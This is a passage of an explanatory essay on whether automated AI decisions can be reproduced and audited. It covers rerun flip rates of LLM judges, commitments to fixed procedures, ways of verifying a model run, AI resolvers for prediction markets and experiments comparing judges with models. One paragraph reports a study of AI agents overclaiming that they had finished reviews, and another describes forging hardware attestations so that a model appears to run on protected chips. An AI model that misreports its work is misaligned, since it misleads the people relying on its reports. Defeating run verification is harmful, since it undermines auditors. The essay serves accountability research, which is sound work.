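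In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts in May, then repeated the run in August under the same general model name. About 19 per cent of the outcomes differed, and the model might have changed in between. In October, repeated runs of a dated version on a single day differed on 21 per cent. Yorke had to measure this ordinary variation to learn that it was large enough to account for the earlier difference.

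A dated version helps only while the provider keeps it running. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study, so Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rank the same ten models instead. The two rankings disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 possible pairs. Anthropic openly released these as different versions, but if a provider switched a general name from one version to the other, a customer could see a change this large without warning.

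### How often a rerun changes the verdict

In an early test, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme deliberately chose hard cases, using 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used an AI model to summarise each case, then asked each of three other models 20 times which side should win, at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. They also tested o1, an early reasoning model with a fixed temperature of 1, on 50 of the questions, and it changed its answer on 14.

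A question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, so two runs picked at random would have disagreed less often than these figures suggest. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers in each pair weighed the same arguments differently, much as the human judges had when they disagreed. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that predicting a winner means accounting for every issue in a case, so the instability rates may not apply to narrower questions, such as what a word in a contract means.

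Those models are now old, but newer ones still vary in their answers. The 2026 studies described here tested them as graders, not on legal disputes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether AI agents had been honest about leaving a review unfinished. The model judged each of 774 reviews eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91 per cent of them. In 43 of the other 69 reviews, its verdicts split over whether the agent had claimed to have covered everything or had only failed to mention the gap.

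Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had two newer models grade 52 AI-written research submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 per cent of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude was more consistent on the individual questions in the grading scheme.

This can happen because a submission must satisfy every relevant question to pass, so one changed answer can reverse the result. If a grader has a 95 per cent chance of repeating its answer to each of 20 separate questions, it will repeat all 20 only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Many of those changes will not affect the result, because the submission fails on another question anyway. Lee and colleagues think Claude more often changed its answers to the questions that decided the result. An organisation that turns a long checklist into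 one pass or fail should therefore rerun the final decision as well as the separate items.

Ayyagari ran each of four LLM judges ten times at temperature 0. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. On one standard set of prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9 per cent of comparisons, while two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13 per cent. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 per cent of the comparisons, but on the rest two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time.

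Yorke's figure of 21 per cent is much higher. The cases may explain part of the difference, since the two models that Yorke compared were almost level overall, which leaves more close calls. Yorke ran each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts on a scale from a tie at 0 to the strongest preference at 2. A further run supplied the strength of preference in this table, so the runs that Yorke checked for changes did not also determine the groups:

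| Strength of preference | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Verdicts change mostly in borderline cases, where a small shift is enough to reverse them. A claimant therefore learns little from an average flip rate. A rerun will almost never change the verdict in a clear case, but the outcome of a borderline case may depend on when the insurer ran it.

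The changes also largely cancel out in totals. Between Yorke's first two October runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100. An organisation that monitors only its total payouts or acceptance rate could miss this variation.

One remedy is to run each case several times and take the majority verdict. For the claimant with a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, two single runs disagree 42 per cent of the time, but two majority verdicts, each from nine runs, disagree only about 18 per cent of the time. Voting does not make the result more consistent for a claimant whose chance is exactly 50 per cent, so the organisation would have to settle that case some other way, such as by sending it to a person.

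### What exact repetition leaves unchanged

Deterministic serving would bring these flip rates to zero, as long as the organisation kept the same model, software and hardware. Replaying a stored file would then be a much stronger test, because an auditor who got a different decision could rule out ordinary variation and conclude that something had changed since the original run.

Making a model always give the same answer to the same input would not make its decisions less sensitive to irrelevant wording, such as the casual filler words that changed some LLM judges' verdicts. A file with the filler words could still get a different answer from the same file without them, and both answers would be the same on every run.

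The organisation's instructions affect the model's answer, as does the applicant's text. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 under eight sets of instructions and compared the changes in outcome with those from rerunning the same instructions. Telling the model to put accuracy first changed 26.9 per cent of outcomes relative to the standard instructions. Rerunning each of these two sets without changes altered 21.2 and 19.3 per cent of outcomes, or about 20.2 per cent on average, so the new instructions accounted for roughly 6.7 percentage points. The overall score barely changed. Only 26 per cent of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

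New criteria should change some verdicts, so not all of this is a failure of invariance. A clearer example is a sentence describing the task as coding assistance, which was false for the 247 mathematics prompts. It added about 3.8 points, mostly on those prompts. The effect was small, and Yorke, who measured it in two ways, could not rule out zero with one of them.

Another prompt called for only the verdict, with no reasoning first, and omitted several other directions. Outcomes then changed on only 5.6 per cent of reruns, but the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. The judge became more repeatable partly because it declared more ties, so a low flip rate is a poor reason to prefer one prompt to another.

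The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its choice. Researchers deal with this by having the judge evaluate both orders, as Yorke did, or by shuffling the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the possible answers to each question and logged the random seed, the starting number that determines the shuffle, so anyone could recreate the order. Without that record, shuffling would still reduce the bias towards one position, but it would make the decision harder to replay.

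Tests of whether irrelevant details change a model's answer also need careful design. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues to the material that LLM judges read and found that correct verdicts were more likely to flip than wrong ones. This was largely because most of the cues pushed the judge towards the worse answer, so they could only overturn a correct verdict.

Exact repetition also makes borderline cases harder to detect. When a model varies between runs, repeating a borderline case reveals that it is borderline. A deterministic model gives the claimant the same answer every time, which the insurer may mistake for certainty. To find out how close the decision was, an auditor would have to examine the underlying scores, if the provider discloses them, or reword the file in ways that should not matter and check whether the answer changes.

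## Fixing a decision procedure in advance and proving it was followed

Reproducing a decision exactly proves little if the organisation could have chosen its procedure after seeing the case. An insurer might try six prompts on an expensive claim, keep the one that gives the lowest figure, and record only that prompt. An auditor who reran the claim would get the same low figure. To rule this out, the insurer has to fix the procedure before the claim arrives, in a way that lets others detect later changes.

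### Commitments

The usual tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string. An insurer that has published the string for its prompt therefore cannot later pass off a different prompt as the original.

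A plain hash does not always keep the file secret. Suppose the insurer commits to a confidential limit, in whole pounds, above which a person must review the claim. A competitor could hash every number up to 100,000 in under a second and see which one matches. The insurer prevents this by adding a long random number before hashing:

commitment = hash(file + random number)

To open the commitment, the insurer hands over the file and the random number, and the recipient recomputes the hash.

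For an automated decision, the whole procedure has five steps:

1. Before any case arrives, the organisation publishes commitments to the model file, the prompt, the settings and the rules on what evidence the model may see. A public log records the date.
2. When a case arrives, the organisation records the exact input, including any web pages the model retrieves, and commits to that as well.
3. It runs the model.
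4. It publishes the decision, or gives it to the person affected, with a reference to the commitments.
5. An auditor opens the commitments and checks that the decision follows from them.

The organisation could still cheat by committing to ten prompts and revealing only the convenient one, so the log has to show which prompt is in force. It could also run the model several times and publish the answer it prefers. If a model accepts a claim in 70 per cent of runs, an insurer that wants a refusal has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one in five runs (1 − 0.7⁵). One remedy is to fix the random seed by a rule, for example by hashing the claim number with a random number that a third party publishes after the insurer has committed.

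Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues set out this approach in the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that publishing source code is not enough for accountability, because readers cannot tell whether it is the code that ran. They also consider publication unnecessary, because an organisation can prove facts about a program while keeping it secret. Their goal is *procedural regularity*, meaning that the organisation applied the same procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person.

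Kroll and colleagues use the US green-card lottery as an example. In 2011 the State Department cancelled a draw because a programming error had picked about 90 per cent of the winners from people who applied on the first two days. The department could use commitments to fix its program, the list of entrants and a secret random number in advance, then combine that number with one drawn in public. No official could steer the result, and entrants could confirm that the department had followed the procedure. A correctly executed program can still contain a mistake, so Kroll and colleagues also recommend testing the program and proving properties of it before use.

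### Four ways to check the run

An auditor who has the commitments still needs evidence that the committed model produced the published answer. There are four main ways to get it:

| Method | What a pass shows | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | The committed model gives exactly this answer to the recorded input | Their own computer and software |
| Replay within a tolerance | The committed model could have given this answer, allowing for rounding | Their own computer and software, and the choice of tolerance |
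| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this answer, though the checker never sees the model | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded the committed software and signed the answer | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

*Full replay* is the simplest to understand. The auditor has to be able to run the model, so replay works for open models, or where a provider lets the auditor use the provider's computers. The organisation also has to use deterministic serving, which is slower. Replaying a decision takes about as much computation as the original run, but an auditor can check a sample. If an organisation departs from its procedure in 5 per cent of cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one departure. Sampling gives much less assurance to a single claimant, because the auditor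 will probably not pick their case.

*Replay within a tolerance* does not require deterministic serving. The checker feeds the finished answer into their own copy of the model and checks how it scores each token. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues had the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so nearly all tokens should match and any differences should be small. Within 300 tokens, the checker could distinguish the proper model from a cheaper, heavily compressed version almost perfectly, without extra work by the provider.

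In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had the provider store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In their tests, the fingerprint exposed every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

The tolerance matters most in borderline cases. If "accept" and "refuse" are so nearly tied that rounding could decide between them, either answer will pass the check, so a dishonest insurer could refuse all such claimants.

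A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it ran the committed model correctly without revealing the model. The provider turns every step of the calculation into equations and encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker tests a point picked at random from 2¹²⁸, a false claim has less than one chance in 10³² of passing. The provider also mixes in random values so that the checker learns nothing about the model from the numbers it sees.

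These proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, an insurer deciding 1,000 claims a day would need up to 250 hours to prove each day's decisions. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. Such systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model first, and the proof covers the converted version.

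*Secure hardware* adds far less computing overhead. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the software they loaded. The signing key is specific to the chip, and the manufacturer certifies it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that using these features slowed language models on NVIDIA's H100 chips by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs.

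This protection depends on nobody tampering with the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make a model appear to be running on protected NVIDIA chips when it was not. The attack requires physical access, which an outside hacker seldom has but an organisation running its own servers does. An auditor who suspects the organisation should therefore give less weight to attestations from its own servers than to those from a data centre the organisation doesn't control.

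None of the four methods shows that the input was true or complete. If the insurer left a medical report out of the file, the committed model would still have run correctly on what remained. An organisation that rents a closed model doesn't have the model file, so it cannot commit to it. The provider would have to publish the commitment and supply the proof or attestation.

### Disputes over who won a bet

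Fixing a procedure matters in prediction markets because payouts depend on the decision. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and somebody must then decide whether it did. At Kalshi, a US exchange, staff decide. Polymarket, another large platform, relies on UMA, a system that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger designed so that nobody can secretly alter it. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, with larger stakes carrying more votes. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, fewer than 1 per cent of those settled through UMA.

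Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, describes four disputes in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by an arm of a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies:

- More than $6 million was at stake on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. It was unclear whether official information or credible reporting should decide the contract.
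- A contract on territorial control in Ukraine depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.
- A contract on the end of a US government shutdown depended on when a federal website showed that it was over. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but staff did not update the site until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.
- Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers, which the BBC and others called a suit. The market initially resolved to "Yes", but UMA's voters changed it to "No".

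Replacing the voters with an AI model would do little about some of these problems. A model instructed to follow the website would also have chosen 13 November, because the fault was in the contract's terms.

The case for replacing the voters rests mainly on their conflicts of interest, since token holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how these markets work, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of votes and the top 13 more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a decision. The survey also explains that voters have an incentive to side with the majority even when they think it is wrong. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

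### An AI judge chosen when the contract is created

Under Hall's proposal, whoever creates a contract names a dated version of a language model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. The creator commits to these choices on the blockchain, and traders can inspect them before they bet. When the contract is due to be settled, the model runs and its answer determines who gets paid.

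Hall argues that the model has no money on the outcome and cannot take a bribe. Hall adds that it has to be predictable but not perfect, because traders who know its weaknesses can allow for them in the price.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models "aren't designed to give the same answer twice". On a close question, the payout could depend on which run counted. The platform could largely solve this by using an open model with deterministic serving, so that any trader with suitable hardware could rerun the decision. A dated version of a closed model is a weaker choice because the provider might withdraw it before a long contract ends.

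The evidence can also change, since the same web search may return different pages on Monday and Friday. Unless the platform saves what the model read, a trader who gets a different answer cannot tell whether the model or the evidence changed. Hall acknowledges that someone could plant stories in the chosen sources, and recommends using several independent ones and starting with low-stakes contracts. Publishing the prompt also gives traders time to look for its weak spots.

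### How often models agree with past resolutions

To see whether models could do the voters' job, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that UMA had already settled. The models could search the web. Each answered three times, and the majority answer counted:

| Model | Contracts on which it agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
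|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o with search preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The top three models agreed with UMA almost equally often, so repeatability is a better basis for choosing between them. DeepSeek agreed with UMA on one more contract than Qwen, but gave mixed answers on 32 contracts compared with Qwen's 10. Wen and colleagues relied on the prompt to restrict the models to information from before UMA's decision, so a model may still have seen reports of the result.

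These percentages measure agreement with UMA, and UMA's decisions are a doubtful standard of correctness. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winning vote defines the official outcome and nothing independent checks it. The paper describes a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. UMA's process settled it as "Yes" although the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. A model that correctly answered "No" would be marked wrong in a test scored against UMA.

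If every contract has two possible outcomes and UMA was wrong on 5 per cent of them, DeepSeek's true accuracy is between 84.58 per cent, if the model repeated all of UMA's mistakes, and 94.58 per cent, if it avoided them all. Nobody knows UMA's real error rate on these contracts, and finding it would require independent experts to judge the contracts again without seeing the votes.

Some contracts have no correct answer. Reasonable people disagreed about the suit, for example. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but the market's design allowed only one of them to be marked "True". Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review that would take money from voters who back a wrong outcome, but they exclude ambiguous contracts because there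 is no fact to judge those voters against.

Other disputes may be easy. Liu and colleagues also examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 53.93 per cent ended in "Too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed it. Resolving these may require little more than checking the date. A model that got them right could have a high overall agreement rate while doing much worse on contested facts, and the rate alone would not show this.

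Kalshi's outcomes avoid the problem of token voting, but one company still decides them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three inexpensive models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, most of them presumably undisputed. All three received the same search results, filtered by date. The best single model matched Kalshi's outcomes 82.42 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence matched them 83.43 per cent of the time.

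Voting helped so little because the models made the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have reached about 91 per cent accuracy. For example, one question was whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. All three models found figures that implied cuts of about $825 billion, but answered "No" because no source in the file confirmed that the bill had become law. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76 per cent.

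The models' agreement was still useful for sorting cases. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47 per cent of questions, and on those they matched Kalshi 97.87 per cent of the time. Kota suggests letting the models settle those questions and sending the rest to people. A platform could also commit to that rule in advance, including the confidence level at which a person takes over.

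### The unexplained seeds

Commitments fix a contract's judge before trading begins, but someone still chooses which model and prompt to commit to. A contract's creator could privately test hundreds of prompts, pick one that leans towards "Yes", and then bet on "Yes". Other traders could verify every step of the run and find nothing wrong. A similar problem made people suspicious of the elliptic curves in a US cryptographic standard for more than 20 years.

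An elliptic curve is an equation whose solutions can serve as the basis for digital signatures, which let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of curves in 2000. Most of each equation was already fixed, but someone had to choose one large number in it. If a curve had a secret mathematical weakness, anyone who knew about it could forge signatures.

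To guard against this, the designers applied a hash function to a seed, an arbitrary string of 160 bits (ones and zeros), and derived the number from the output. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the curve came from its seed. The standard for this method described such curves as "verifiably at random".

The calculation stops someone from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to a seed, but not from trying seeds until one produces a weak curve. If a secret weakness affected one curve in a million, someone who knew of it would need about a million attempts. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gave no explanation for them. Steve Weis asked NIST for source material on the curves, and the agency replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to correspondence he published in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field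 SEED Parameters*.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had forgotten the wording, and the colleague who wrote the code did not remember the details either. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

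In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the joke and that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds were the output of an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock.

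Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to test this. It starts the generator from the clock reading for a given second and tries each successive 20-byte (160-bit) group of output as a seed until one gives a usable curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd group produced from the clock reading at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program also reproduced the seeds of the other four main curves, from readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

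Such a match cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds. Even with 2¹³ groups from each second, more than any of these curves needed, the generator produces only 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed is among them is about one in 2¹²¹.

The discovery shows how little choice the NSA had, though it does not prove that the agency chose the clock readings innocently. Valsorda assumes that it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, which gives about 2³⁰ options, or roughly a billion. An attack described earlier by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange would have needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The NSA could still have found a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but researchers would have to have missed that weakness for 25 years.

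Some of the procedure remains unknown. The reconstructed program accepts roughly twice as many seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the ones left out. For P-256, the same clock reading had already produced an acceptable seed at the 876th attempt, before the published one. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that no one has explained the origin of one seed from another family of curves, or of most of the standard's base points, which are the fixed starting points for calculations on each curve.

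If the NSA had published its program and the clock readings in 2000, anyone could have made this check then. In a better procedure, several organisations would each have committed to a random number, revealed their numbers together, and hashed the combination to produce the seed. Nobody could have controlled the seed as long as at least one organisation chose its number honestly and none could withdraw after seeing the others' numbers.

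A prompt is harder to protect, because its author has to choose the words for their meaning rather than at random. The author's options are also hard to count, since there are endless ways to phrase the same instruction. Hall recommends that platforms settle on standard combinations of model and prompt, mainly so that traders can compare contracts. Standard combinations would also limit the creator of a contract to a short list of choices.

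## Experiments that give AI and people the same cases

An organisation that fixes its model and prompt in advance still needs to know how the model's decisions compare with those of the people it would replace. Past outcomes are a weak guide because they may be wrong. Some researchers instead write a case, decide beforehand which facts should matter, and give the same case to people and a model.

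### Sixty-one judges and one car accident

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented case. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. At the time, Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

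Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case and applies its law. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived at the time, as in two South Dakota precedents in the file.

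The experiment used eight versions of the case, which differed in the court, the location of the accident (Kansas, with both people living in Nebraska, or the reverse), and which of the two people deserved more sympathy. For example, a person might be a paramedic or a drug dealer. Each judge received one version, with both sides' written arguments and the full text of the cited cases, and had 50 minutes to decide.

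Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran it 25 times on each version. The table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy, which had no significant effect on the judges or the model:

| Court | Accident | Designated law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
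| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| Total | | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

In South Dakota, judges chose Kansas law slightly more often when the researchers considered it the wrong choice (9 of 25) than when they considered it the right one (6 of 23). The designated law had no visible effect on their choices.

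The 200 runs are good evidence of repeatability on these files. If GPT-5 departed from the designated law in 1.5 per cent of runs, 200 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one departure. Posner and Saran compare the runs to repeated answers from the same individual, and they are not equivalent to decisions by 200 judges.

Running the same dispute more times also cannot show how the model would handle other disputes. Suppose GPT-5 got one legal dispute in three wrong, and got the same ones wrong every time. An experiment built on a single dispute would still have a two-in-three chance of finding no errors, however often the researchers ran it. The eight versions help a little because the designated answer switches between the two states, so a model that always favoured Kansas would fail half of them.

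The judges and GPT-5 did not work under quite the same conditions. The judges had a time limit and no clerks or colleagues to consult. GPT-5's training data might also have included the original study, although the model could not identify the source when Posner and Saran asked, and sometimes wrongly attributed the materials to Cass Sunstein.

### Consistency and agreement are different findings

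Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro also applied the designated law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79 and Llama 4 Maverick in 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in 50 per cent, slightly below the judges' rate.

GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. An auditor who reran any of its decisions would have got the same answer. The judges' choices make it possible to work out how often each model agreed with them, and to add a program that answers "Nebraska" without reading the file:

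| Decider | Same answer on every rerun | Agreement with GPT-5 | Agreement with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | n/a | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 50% | 41% |
| Always "Nebraska" | Yes | 50% | 69% |

The program that ignores the law agrees with the judges most often, because 42 of the 61 judges chose Nebraska. This is close to the maximum possible agreement. The judges disagreed with each other so much that a program giving the most popular answer in each of the four situations would match only 43 of them, or 70 per cent.

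A claimant can use self-consistency to judge whether a rerun might change the result. But a model can be self-consistent because it repeats the same mistake, as GPT-4.1 did, or because it avoids choosing, as with Yorke's judge model, which became more repeatable partly by declaring more ties. An organisation can use agreement between models to judge whether changing supplier would change its decisions, though the models can share an error, as all three of Kota's did on the Medicaid question. Agreement with people shows whether the model would continue existing practice, including any mistakes in it.

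### Were the judges wrong?

Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, although the designated law required it in 46 per cent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. This differs from sympathy for one party, because a judge can believe that even a drug dealer deserves full compensation. The sample is too small to establish this aversion to caps statistically. But the shortfall was larger under South Dakota's flexible standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points), as one would expect if judges used the discretion the standard gave them.

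Many of the departures came from a simple mistake about residence. In South Dakota, 26 judges departed from the designated law, and 14 of them treated Parker and Rodgers as living in different states. Rodgers had moved away after the accident, but the test depends on where people lived when it happened. Five of these 14 judges applied the cap, so the mistake was not just a way to avoid it.

Legal realists, who hold that morality, policy and formal rules all influence judges, would object to calling every departure from the rules an error. Posner and Saran take this objection seriously and doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The standard lists several factors, and under it a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge who chose Kansas law noted that the accident, the car rental and Parker's long hospital treatment were all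 in Kansas. Since 48 of the 61 judges worked under this standard, much of the gap between them and GPT-5 may reflect legitimate discretion. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, though 13 is a very small sample.

A stronger version of the objection is that judges should sometimes depart from a clear rule to avoid an injustice, so a perfect score for following the rule could be a defect. An earlier experiment is more directly relevant to this version.

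Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on the real case of a Yugoslav army chief convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed the aid towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, which supported overturning the conviction, and others received one that did not. In some versions of the case the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he publicly mocked the tribunal. The judges tended to discount the precedent and favour the remorseful defendant, although remorse was irrelevant to the legal question.

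Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to law students, who followed precedent more than the judges had and were less swayed by sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which decided like the students, and prompting did not make it decide like the judges. This counts against the model if experience teaches judges when to set a rule aside, but not if experience only makes them more confident in their own preferences.

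One reply to the realists is that people cannot predict or challenge a departure from the law that the judge does not announce. In South Dakota, 17 judges avoided the cap even though the designated law required them to apply it, and none of them mentioned the cap in their opinions. If they were trying to do justice, the losing side could not see that or argue against it on appeal. In Wyoming, both judges who avoided the cap openly relied on a public policy exception. Courts can also openly reject caps for everyone. Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck them down, and that the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment.

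Hidden discretion also affects how much money the parties receive. Thirteen judges received identical files for the South Dakota version in which the accident happened in Kansas and Parker was the more sympathetic party. Seven would have let Parker have the full $750,000, and six would have limited her to $250,000.

This reply does not show that a rule-following model would be better overall. Courts struck down the caps because some judges were willing to reject existing law, and a model that always applied it would never do that. Such preferences are also visible in some models' opinions. GPT-4o showed some aversion to the cap in the choice-of-law case, and 7 of its 21 wrong opinions mentioned the cap.

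### Does the better advocate win?

A judge should listen to both sides, but the outcome should not depend too heavily on who has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether it does, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each appeal had disagreed, so there was no undisputed right answer.

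Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis assigned the sides at random, so over many trials no advocate had stronger cases than another. They measured how much the advocate mattered with this formula:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

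Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if the same one always wins.

Across all pairs of advocates, the 20 judge set-ups scored between 0.08 and 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. When the advocates were most unequal, the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

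Some of this effect is legitimate, since a good advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise miss. To see how much content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, with only one side given the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore made some difference, though the test does not show how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from it.

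A low persuadability score is not necessarily good either. A judge that ignored both arguments and tossed a coin would score about 0. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score when set to minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments, its verdict changed in 58 per cent of trials. When it had decided without any arguments and was then given only an argument for the other side, it switched 82 per cent of the time.

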